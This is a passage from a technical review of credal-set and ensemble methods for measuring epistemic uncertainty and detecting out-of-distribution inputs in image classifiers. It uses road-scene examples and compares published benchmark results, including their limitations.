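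The type of model sometimes affected AUROC more than the choice of score did. On the ships with added weather and noise, AUROC for the Hartley measure ranged from 73.0% with variational Bayesian networks to 90.8% with one of the ensembles that need less compute. For any one model, the best and worst scores differed in AUROC by 4 to 11 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the Hartley measure does well because it reflects more of the set's structure, while the entropy difference uses only the set's highest and lowest entropy. With two classes, the probability intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1 both give an entropy difference of 1 bit, although the second is twice as wide. They rule out numerical optimisation errors as the explanation because the entropy difference has an exact formula for two classes.

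The study compared only epistemic scores, so it left out the plain entropy of the averaged prediction, a strong baseline in the wrapper's own experiments. It also tested only credal sets built from intervals, and its detection benchmarks had at most ten classes. The Hartley measure sums over groups of classes, so it would need far more computation for a street-scene network with 19 classes. The Wasserstein score avoids that sum, needs no credal set, and on average came within 0.6 points of the Hartley measure.

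## Which neural networks learn to predict credal sets directly?

Two network designs replace the ordinary output layer and learn to predict a credal set directly. Credal deep ensembles output an interval for every class, and random-set neural networks output a degree of belief for selected groups of classes. The credal wrapper instead builds its sets from networks trained in the ordinary way, each to output one distribution. Four other methods also keep the ordinary output layer, but either change how the members of an ensemble are trained or work out which other predictions would fit the training data almost as well as those of a single network. The OOD tests of all these methods use image classification, mostly with small photographs, and none uses road scenes.

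### Networks that output intervals

In a credal deep ensemble, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, every network has two outputs per class instead of one. The midpoint $m_k$ plays the role of the ordinary logit, and the half-length $h_k$, which cannot be negative, says how far the logit may move either way. A modified softmax turns them into a lower and an upper probability:

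$$q_k^L = \frac{e^{m_k - h_k}}{e^{m_k - h_k} + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{m_j}}, \qquad q_k^U = \frac{e^{m_k + h_k}}{e^{m_k + h_k} + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{m_j}}.$$

To calculate each bound, the network shifts the logit of that class and leaves the others at their midpoints. If the deer from the first example has logit midpoints of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist, and every half-length is 1, the probability intervals are 84% to 98% for car, 2% to 12% for pedestrian and 1% to 5% for cyclist. Applying the ordinary softmax separately to the lower and upper logits would not work, because each set of results would add up to 1. Unless the two sets were identical, at least one class would have a lower bound above its upper bound.

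For a batch of $B$ training images, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} -\log q^U_{n,y_n} \;+\; \frac{1}{\delta B}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{hardest}} -\log q^L_{n,y_n}.$$

The first term raises the upper probability of each true label $y_n$ across the whole batch. The second raises the lower probability, but only for the share $\delta$ of images on which it is smallest. Focusing on these hard images follows distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods that train a model for the worst of several plausible data distributions. Hard images may belong to groups that are rare in the training data, such as pedestrians at dusk, but that might be more common once the model is deployed.

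The derivatives of the loss explain the width of the intervals. As the half-length of the true class grows, the first term falls at the rate $1 - q^U$ and the second rises at the rate $1 - q^L$. If the second term covered every image, its rate would always be at least as large, so training would shrink every interval to a point, as Wang and colleagues observed. With $\delta = 0.5$, only the first term acts on the easier half of the batch, where it can only widen the intervals. No training image shows an unfamiliar object, so the loss never directly trains the network to give such objects wide intervals, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

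A credal deep ensemble averages its members' lower bounds and their upper bounds, whereas the wrapper takes the extremes. With averaging, one faulty network in a hundred can move a bound by at most one percentage point. But averaging also hides disagreement between members, so the ensemble relies on the interval widths that each member has learned. If three networks had zero-width intervals and each assigned probability 1 to a different one of three classes, the averaged set would contain only the uniform distribution and its epistemic score would be zero, whereas the wrapper would give every class an interval from 0 to 1.

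Wang and colleagues reported that credal deep ensembles had higher accuracy and better epistemic uncertainty estimates than ordinary deep ensembles with three network architectures. A later paper, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), confirms the gain over deep ensembles but shows no clear gain over the credal wrapper. Its comparison used ResNet-18 networks with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, AUROC was 90.6% for a deep ensemble scored by mutual information, 91.2% for a credal deep ensemble and 91.6% for the wrapper. With Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the figures were 90.0%, 91.8% and 91.6%, in the same order.

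The same paper reports two failures of credal deep ensembles. When the familiar data were CIFAR-100 and the shifted data were a corrupted version of it, the intervals were so narrow that the solver had difficulty computing the entropy difference. In a test on tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those used for the training data, rejecting the most uncertain images lowered accuracy on the rest.

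### Training each member for a different shift

CreDRO, which Wang and colleagues propose in that paper, also emphasizes hard images but uses ordinary networks. Each network trains on a different share of every batch, made up of the images with the highest loss. With five networks and the default setting, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. In a batch of 128 images, the first network trains on the hardest 64 and the last trains on all of them. The credal set is the same per-class envelope that the wrapper uses.

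Picking the hardest images is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight the training set. If $\ell_n$ is the loss on image $n$ and its weight $w_n$ may lie anywhere between 0 and $1/\delta$, with the weights averaging 1, then

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ell_n \;=\; \frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{hardest}} \ell_n .$$

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5. Their ordinary average is 0.6. With $\delta = 0.5$, the adversary gives the last two a weight of 2 and the others 0, which raises the average to 1.05. Training on this loss prepares the network for future data in which any kind of training image may be up to twice as common as before.

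Reweighting the training set can account for a vehicle meeting more dusk scenes than the set contained, but it can't add an object that the set lacks, such as the mattress. Most of the OOD tests use new classes, so the theory does not explain why CreDRO should do well on them.

In its own paper's tests, CreDRO did well, reaching an AUROC of 92.5% with 20 members and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images. Changing only the training, and still using mutual information, raised AUROC from 90.6% to 91.6%. Changing only the representation, by putting the credal wrapper around ordinary networks, raised it by the same amount. The two gains are nearly additive, since both changes together raised AUROC by 1.9 points.

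It is less clear that the gain comes from the assumed shift. Wang and colleagues varied the smallest share of each batch used to train a member from 50% to 90%, and AUROC against CIFAR-100 stayed between 91.2% and 91.4% with five members. They interpret this as robustness to the setting. But when every member learns from at least 90% of each batch, the ensemble is close to an ordinary one, so an advantage due to different assumed shifts should have shrunk. The training also produced more accurate classifiers (96.4%, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary ensemble), which may account for some of the improved detection.

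An experiment with wrong labels supports this explanation. Mislabelled images also have high losses, so a method that concentrates on hard images might learn the wrong labels. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, CreDRO scored 83.6% against CIFAR-100, the wrapper 81.7%, and a variant that selected images at random 78.9%, so selecting by loss matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that mislabelled images have erratic losses, while images from rare groups stay hard throughout training. All three methods still did considerably worse than with clean labels.

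They also compared the envelope with the smaller set that contains only mixtures of the members' predictions. The envelope was slightly better on every OOD collection and at every ensemble size, by 0.4 points against CIFAR-100 with five members and 0.2 with twenty. The extra distributions in the envelope raised the score more for OOD images than for familiar ones. This gives some empirical support for the wrapper's larger set, in addition to the computational argument.

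Neither method adds much training time. Training five ResNet-18 networks on one graphics processor took 6,260 seconds with ordinary training, 6,568 with CreDRO and 6,760 with a credal deep ensemble. Running the networks on the test images took about 2 seconds, but computing the upper and lower entropies took 116 seconds for CreDRO, 165 for the credal deep ensemble and 308 for the set of mixtures. As with the credal wrapper, the general-purpose solver probably accounts for much of this time.

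### Belief in groups of classes

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network that has outputs for groups of classes as well as for single classes. For an image of a pedestrian, the target is 1 for "pedestrian" and for every group that includes it, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and 0 for all other outputs. The outputs are beliefs, which serve as lower probabilities, and the belief masses follow from them in the same way as for the Hartley measure.

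One of the paper's examples can be restated with road objects. Suppose the mass is 0.5 for pedestrian, 0.1 for debris and 0.4 for "pedestrian or cyclist". The last mass could belong to either class, so the probability of a pedestrian lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and that of a cyclist between 0 and 0.4. The probability of debris is exactly 0.1. When a single distribution is needed, the network divides each group's mass equally among its classes,

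$$\mathrm{BetP}(k) = \sum_{A \ni k} \frac{m(A)}{|A|},$$

which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This is called the pignistic probability, and it lies at the centre of mass of the credal set.

The training targets never put any mass on a group, because every label names exactly one class. Mass on "pedestrian or cyclist" appears when the network's output for the pair exceeds the sum of its outputs for the two classes. For the distant figure, a network trained on thousands of such figures should ideally output 0.5 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 1 for the pair. That leaves no mass on the pair, and the credal set is a single point, as it should be for purely aleatoric uncertainty. With an unfamiliar object, the output for a group need not equal the sum of the outputs for its members. But as with credal deep ensembles, the training data contains no examples of what to output for such an object.

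With $N$ classes there are $2^N$ possible groups of classes, or 524,288 for the 19 Cityscapes classes, so the network needs a short list. Manchingal and colleagues extract internal features of the training images from a network already trained on the classes. They compress these features to three dimensions and fit an ellipsoid around 95% of each class. For each group, they divide the volume that all its ellipsoids share by the total volume those ellipsoids cover, then keep the groups with the highest ratios.

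The pair of pedestrian and cyclist would probably be on the list because they look alike, while pedestrian and debris might not be. The network could then represent uncertainty between a pedestrian and a cyclist much more precisely than between a pedestrian and debris. The list reflects confusions within the training data, and an unfamiliar object may cause others.

Manchingal and colleagues report that their networks beat deep ensembles and several Bayesian methods at OOD detection. The tests paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN and with landscape photographs, handwritten digits with clothing and with Japanese characters, and ImageNet with ImageNet-O. The two detection scores are the entropy of the pignistic probability, which measures total uncertainty, and the width of the credal set. In the example above, the entropy is 1.16 bits, the same as for an ordinary network with the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).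 The width does use the set, and it was especially helpful on ImageNet-O, where plain entropy had also failed in the credal wrapper's experiments.

The method uses one network and one pass per image, plus some extra outputs, so it takes less compute to train and run than an ensemble. Choosing the groups requires an already trained network. Neither the CreDRO paper nor the later comparison of credal predictors includes random-set networks, so it is hard to say how they rank against the other methods here.

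### Predictions that fit almost as well

Relative likelihood can also determine which distributions belong in a credal set. A network's relative likelihood is the probability it gives to the training labels, divided by the probability that the best-fitting network gives them. Networks above a threshold $\alpha$ count as plausible. In the earlier example, the training labels were four times as probable under network A as under B, so B's relative likelihood is 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.2$, both are plausible, and the probability of a pedestrian lies between 20% and 90%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, only A is plausible. Unlike credal model averaging, this method requires no prior.

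Löhr, Hofman and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2025. Their relative-likelihood ensembles train several networks from deliberately varied initial weights and stop training each one when it reaches its likelihood threshold. The minimum and maximum over the networks again give the intervals. In the CreDRO paper's comparison, these ensembles scored 91.6% against CIFAR-100, level with the credal wrapper, and took 7% longer to train than an ordinary ensemble. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, instead describe them as requiring slightly less computation than other ensembles because of the early stopping.

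Hofman and colleagues' decalibration method avoids this by starting from one trained network. It adds a constant $t$ to the logit of one class on every training image and measures how much the likelihood of the labels falls. The largest and smallest shifts that keep the relative likelihood above $\alpha$ determine the bounds for that class. Shifting all the logits together would explore more alternatives, but finding the lower bounds would be a difficult optimisation problem, so Hofman and colleagues shift one logit at a time in their experiments.

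Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on each of 1,000 training images, split evenly between two classes. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the logit may move by about 0.32 in either direction. With 10,000 such images, it may move by only 0.10, so the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

For a new input to which the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the shifted probability is

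$$\frac{p_k\, e^{t}}{1 - p_k + p_k\, e^{t}}.$$

The permitted shifts come from the training data and are the same for every new input. The credal set therefore depends only on the softmax output, which is a serious limitation for detecting unfamiliar objects. With a permitted shift of 0.32, if the distant figure and the mattress both produce 50% pedestrian and 50% cyclist, decalibration gives both an interval of 42% to 58% for pedestrian. The deer that the network labelled as a car with 93.6% confidence gets an interval of 91% to 95% for car, and the procedure cannot reveal that this confidence was misplaced.

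Hofman and colleagues say that the ensemble methods have slightly higher AUROC. The gap is wider in a later paper from largely the same group. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% for decalibration and 91.8% for the credal wrapper around ten networks, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images. Part of this difference comes from the choice of score, since the figures were 87.9% and 91.1% when the average width of the intervals replaced the entropy difference.

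Decalibration needs no training beyond the original network, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text and would be impractical to retrain ten times. They also used CIFAR-10 test images that many people had labelled to check whether the sets contain the true class probabilities. A user can change $\alpha$ to get either narrow sets or sets that usually contain the distribution of human answers, whereas the credal wrapper produces only one set per image.

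Credal ensemble distillation, which Wang and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2026, also aims to produce a credal set with a single network. It trains that network to reproduce an ensemble's probability intervals. The ensemble still has to be trained once, but the vehicle would not have to run it.

### Counting similar training images

Löhr and colleagues also propose a predictor that makes the set depend on how many training images resemble the new one. They take a trained network and remove its last layer, leaving a vector of features for each image. The features of all the training images go into memory with their labels. For a new image with features $z$, the evidence for class $k$ is

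$$e_k = \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where only the 200 nearest training images count. The total evidence is $e = \sum_k e_k$, and the central prediction is $\hat p_k = e_k / e$. The method then treats the evidence as if it were a number of observations and keeps every distribution $p$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

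The permitted divergence from $\hat p$ grows as the evidence near the image decreases. The final set bounds each class's probability by the smallest and largest values among the distributions within that divergence.

Suppose the distant figure has evidence of 50 for pedestrian and 50 for cyclist, and the mattress has only 0.05 for each. The central prediction is 50% in both cases. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the interval for pedestrian is 48% to 52% for the figure and 10% to 90% for the mattress. The result for the deer also differs from the one under decalibration. If all the deer's nearest neighbours were cars but their total evidence was only 0.01, the interval for car would run from 0.6% to 100%.

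Evidence falls off quickly with distance. The width $\sigma$ is 0.55 times the typical distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour, so a neighbour at that distance contributes 0.19 and one twice as far away about 0.001. In effect, the predictor measures distance in feature space and builds a credal set from it. It resembles the density-based pseudo-counts that Carlotti and colleagues proposed for evidential learning and has the same weakness. If the network maps a deer to nearly the same features as a car, the evidence will be high and the set narrow. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends entirely on feature quality.

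Training takes about as much compute as training one network, roughly a tenth of what the ensembles in the comparison need. The stored features for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 512 numbers per image, take up about 46 megabytes. A driving dataset would need far more storage, but replacing the stored features with as few as 1,000 cluster centres left AUROC largely unchanged on CIFAR-10.

Löhr and colleagues also added increasingly severe corruptions to CIFAR-10 images and microscope images of blood cells. As accuracy fell, the new predictor's intervals widened substantially on average, while the other methods' intervals widened only a little.

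### How large are the differences?

Löhr and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods so far. All the methods use ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ensembles have ten members, and the epistemic score is the entropy difference. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
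| Credal wrapper | 91.8 ± 0.0 | 91.2 ± 0.1 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| CreDRO | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 0.1 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.1 | 96.9 ± 0.7 | 91.7 ± 0.3 |
| Decalibration | 85.9 ± 0.1 | 85.7 ± 0.1 | 91.1 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 0.3 |
| Local relative likelihood | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.5 | 94.1 ± 0.2 |

CreDRO and the credal wrapper differ here by at most 0.1 points, no more than the variation between runs. In the CreDRO paper, Wang and colleagues found that CreDRO led by 0.9 points against CIFAR-100, several times the variation between their runs. CreDRO with ten members scored 92.1% in that paper and 91.8% here, while the wrapper scored 91.6% there, with twice as many members, and 91.8% here. The two groups presumably trained the same kind of network slightly differently. A standard deviation over three runs of one training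 recipe does not include that source of variation, so a lead of less than a point is weak evidence even when results vary little between runs.

By the same standard, the local predictor's lead over the wrapper is more substantial, but nobody has yet reproduced it. The lead is 1.3 points against CIFAR-100 and 2.1 against Places365, both well beyond the variation between runs. It is 0.9 points against SVHN, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, so some doubt remains after three runs. The local predictor also leads when the score is average width instead of entropy difference.

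Another reason for caution is that these researchers are testing their own methods. Kaizheng Wang and Fabio Cuzzolin co-wrote the papers on the credal wrapper, credal deep ensembles, random-set networks and CreDRO. Timo Löhr, Paul Hofman and Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote those on relative-likelihood ensembles, decalibration and the local predictor. Each group's latest method ranks first in that group's latest tables. Löhr and colleagues proposed neither CreDRO nor the wrapper, however, so the tie they report between those two is probably the more reliable result.

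Their tables also omit a plain deep ensemble scored by entropy, which was a strong baseline in the credal wrapper's experiments, and any detector that uses feature distance without a credal set. Since the local predictor is built on feature distance, comparing it with such a detector would show how much the credal set adds.

In one test, blood cells were the familiar images and breast ultrasound scans were the OOD images. The credal wrapper's AUROC was 2.5% and CreDRO's was 2.4%, far worse than guessing, while the local predictor's was 98.3%. The wrapper and CreDRO almost always gave a scan a lower epistemic score than a blood cell. Their ensemble members apparently all made the same wrong prediction for the scans, and disagreed more about the cells they had been trained to recognise.

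## Does high epistemic uncertainty mean that an input is out of distribution?

High epistemic uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is out of distribution (OOD). The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong label for an object absent from the training data, and they can disagree about a rare object that belongs to the training distribution. Uncertainty scores still detect many OOD inputs because predictions are often less certain on unfamiliar inputs, but a classifier's training doesn't guarantee this. The evidence comes from image classification, mathematical models and a little text classification, not from road scenes.

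### Uncertainty about labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most OOD detectors measure the wrong quantity. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits the input, not whether the input came from another distribution. A network trained to tell cars from trucks needs to learn only the features that distinguish them. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may confidently call it a truck.

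Suppose three networks classify a deer, and each assigns 98% to car, 1% to pedestrian and 1% to cyclist. The mutual information is zero because the three predictions are identical. The credal set contains a single distribution, so the entropy difference, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision are also zero. The entropy of the average is only 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for the distant figure.

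If the training data include only a handful of wheelchair users, all labelled as pedestrians, the three networks may have learned different rules from them. Their predictions may then conflict as much as in the running example, which had a mutual information score of 0.35 bits. The wheelchair user would then score higher than the deer, despite being in-distribution. A credal set does not correct this order, because it also widens as the networks disagree more.

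Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet can assign high uncertainty to familiar images and low uncertainty to OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct and the networks are less certain. When the familiar images were limited to such photographs, uncertainty scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores did no better than guessing on photographs of striped textures, which were OOD. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

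Most of these scores came from single networks, so the results are stronger evidence against entropy than against epistemic scores. An ideal epistemic score would not increase just because a photograph has several correct labels. It might still miss the striped textures, since several networks can confidently assign them the same wrong label.

### Would unlimited data remove the uncertainty?

Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD. With unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. They illustrated this by putting a Bayesian last layer on a trained network and having it classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

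This argument assumes that enough familiar data will determine the model's predictions everywhere. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two types of input. All the training data are of type 0, and their labels are coin flips. Every type 1 label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The type 0 labels carry no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information between it and the type 1 label remains 1 bit no matter how many type 0 examples the model is trained on. One labelled type 1 example reveals the hidden bit and removes the uncertainty.

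Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data could reduce, but this definition doesn't specify which data. A few labelled recordings of snowstorms could reveal far more about how pedestrians look in a snowstorm than a million more recordings of dry roads. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from other sources would remove. The second part matters most for unfamiliar inputs.

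The division is less sharp when the training data contain a few examples of the unfamiliar type. Young shows that more data then reduce the uncertainty, but hardly at all until the training set is large enough to contain about one such example. If snowstorms appear in one recording per million, a random sample of 100,000 recordings has a 90% chance of containing none.

Li and colleagues' limit argument therefore holds for models whose weights the familiar data can determine, such as their three-class last layer, but not for Bayesian inference in general. However, an ensemble only approximates Bayesian inference, and its members can agree even where the data do not determine the answer.

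### Ensembles whose members come to agree

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how epistemic uncertainty can disappear when the models in an ensemble are themselves averages. Suppose half the networks in a large collection are certain that an unfamiliar object is a pedestrian, and the other half are certain it is a cyclist. The mutual information score for the individual networks is 1 bit. If an engineer averages the networks in random pairs and treats each pair as one model, half of the pairs contain one network of each kind and predict 50% for each class, so the score falls to 0.5 bits. The score is 0.22 bits for groups of four and approaches zero for very large groups, because every group then makes almost the same prediction.

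The total uncertainty is 1 bit throughout. Averaging only moves the disagreement inside the groups, where the standard decomposition counts it as aleatoric.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, comparing them first individually and then in larger groups, up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information scores for photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero and AUROC slowly declined. The decline in AUROC was modest but, according to Kirsch, about as large as the gap between the best methods and simple baselines.

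Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network may itself behave like an ensemble, because it contains many different sub-networks and its layers average their outputs. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks left accuracy about the same but reduced mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images. AUROC against images of clothing still rose slightly, which is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kirsch notes that other researchers found a significant decline in detection when they widened similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

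The loss of scale matters in a vehicle even if inputs keep the same uncertainty ranking. An alarm threshold chosen for the old networks could miss most unfamiliar objects after an upgrade to wider ones. Engineers would have to choose a new threshold for each version of the network.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. From one wide network trained on digits, he selected ten overlapping sub-networks that were each accurate but as different as possible from the others. Their mutual information scores came close to those of ten separately trained networks. But the entropy of their average prediction was worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the original network's output, so recovering disagreement does not always improve detection. As Kirsch acknowledges, the experiment fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

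### How much does disagreement add?

Even where members do disagree, the disagreement may contain little information beyond the members' own confidence. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. For the average prediction, $U$ equals the members' average $U$ plus the label-wise variance between them. In the running example this is 0.66 = 0.49 + 0.17.

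If disagreement among an ensemble's members were an independent sign of unfamiliarity, it should be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones with the same average member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues made this comparison for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, but at the same average uncertainty, the difference was a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

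Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. They concluded that disagreement among an ensemble's networks mostly indicates how much a larger network would help.

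Their shifted images all showed known classes, such as CIFAR-10 classes photographed for another collection, so the study provides no direct evidence about unknown objects. Xia and Bouganis (2022) provided such evidence in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD collections, including plants and animals, medical images and random noise. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent. Energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator.

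| Score | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 85.98 | 88.21 |
| Average of the members' entropies | – | 88.07 |
| Mutual information | – | 83.46 |
| Energy, averaged over the members | 88.56 | 90.16 |

Mutual information across five networks detected out-of-distribution inputs less well than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. Mutual information is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their own entropies. With three classes, the entropy of the average prediction cannot exceed 1.585 bits, so if the members' own entropies average 1.5 bits, mutual information is at most 0.085 bits. An unfamiliar image that makes every member unsure can therefore get a low mutual information score because the members' entropies are high, even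 though those high entropies are a good sign that the image is unfamiliar.

The exception was ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to produce confident predictions. Mutual information did best on that dataset, and epistemic scores also did best in the credal wrapper's experiments.

The table also shows that an ensemble can help detect OOD inputs even when disagreement between its members does not. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member is a separate OOD detector with its own errors, and that averaging the members' scores cancels some of those errors. If they are right, an engineer should choose the score that works best for a single network and average it over the ensemble.

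Later theory supports the sceptical reading of ensemble disagreement, though in models much simpler than deep networks. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied regression models that train only the last layer, on fixed random features, with more features than training examples. They proved that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members equals the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model. This variance therefore measures the effect of more capacity, as Abe and colleagues had suggested, and generally has no standard statistical interpretation as uncertainty.

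Young derived a formula for ensembles that fit their training data exactly. The variance of their predictions for an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of the input in directions that the training data leave unconstrained. Doubling the starting scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty with no change in the data. This is a serious objection to treating the variance as an amount of uncertainty, much like the objection to evidential networks, whose vacuity depends on a training setting. It is a weaker objection to using the variance as a detector. Changing $\alpha$ multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same, and the other factor does tend to be larger for inputs that differ from the training data.

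None of these studies tested credal scores. The Hartley measure did better than mutual information on most of the small-image benchmarks described earlier, so the results for mutual information may not fully apply to credal scores. But a credal wrapper uses only the ensemble members' predictions, so if the members agree on a wrong label, its intervals will be narrow regardless of which score is computed from them.

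### Comparing the input with the training data

One reply to Li and colleagues is to measure unfamiliarity more directly, by checking whether the input's features resemble those of the training data. A common score of this kind is the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the feature vector $z$ from the layer before the output, and computes the distance to the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

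The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within classes, so a deviation raises the score more in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose cars have an average of 0 on two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An object with features (2, 0) gets a score of 4, while one with (0, 1) gets 100, even though the second object is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

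The deer that three networks all classify as a car could still get a high score if its features lie far from those of real cars. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several feature-based methods among the best OOD detectors in their survey, including deep deterministic uncertainty, which estimates the density of training features around the input. These methods need one network and one pass, so they take much less computation than ensembles. Löhr and colleagues' local predictor is also feature-based and widens the credal set when few training images have similar features. They point out that its central prediction is a kernel-based counterpart of the Gaussian class models behind the Mahalanobis distance. The local predictor succeeded on the ultrasound scans, where the credal wrapper failed almost completely, which shows that features can reveal unfamiliar images that an ensemble's predictions do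 not.

Features can also fail to reveal out-of-distribution inputs, because the network learned them for telling the known classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Because the training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, the two had almost the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

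To estimate how much of the error was unavoidable for any feature-based score, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would need the OOD images in advance. On difficult collections, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. With a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

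Actual detectors did worse than that because they also use features that don't help distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features for a particular OOD collection, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose features this way without knowing what will turn up on the road.

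Even a perfect model of the training data would not be enough to detect OOD inputs as well as possible. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 86%. A detector that flags larger numbers reaches 92%, because the OOD inputs happen to be larger on average. Li and colleagues use this example to show that the best detector depends on where OOD inputs come from, as well as on the familiar data.

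### Training with outliers

If the best detector depends on the OOD inputs, a natural response is to collect some and use them in training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If the network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a deer, the term is 3.08, compared with a minimum of 1.10, so training pushes the output toward equal probabilities. Unlike ordinary classifier training, this directly penalizes confident outputs for objects outside the network's classes.

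Li and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using small photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on familiar classes, especially on shifted images, where accuracy fell by more than 10%. For a vehicle, this could mean better warnings about a mattress but worse recognition of pedestrians in light snow, a poor trade-off if snow is much more common than mattresses on the road. Choosing the outliers is also a central difficulty when researchers apply this kind of training to road scenes.

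Training a network with a separate class for outliers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but it did not do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Predicting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the network's errors whether or not the input is OOD. By that standard, an alarm for the wheelchair user is useful if the network was about to label the person as a cyclist, even though the alarm is false by the definition of OOD.

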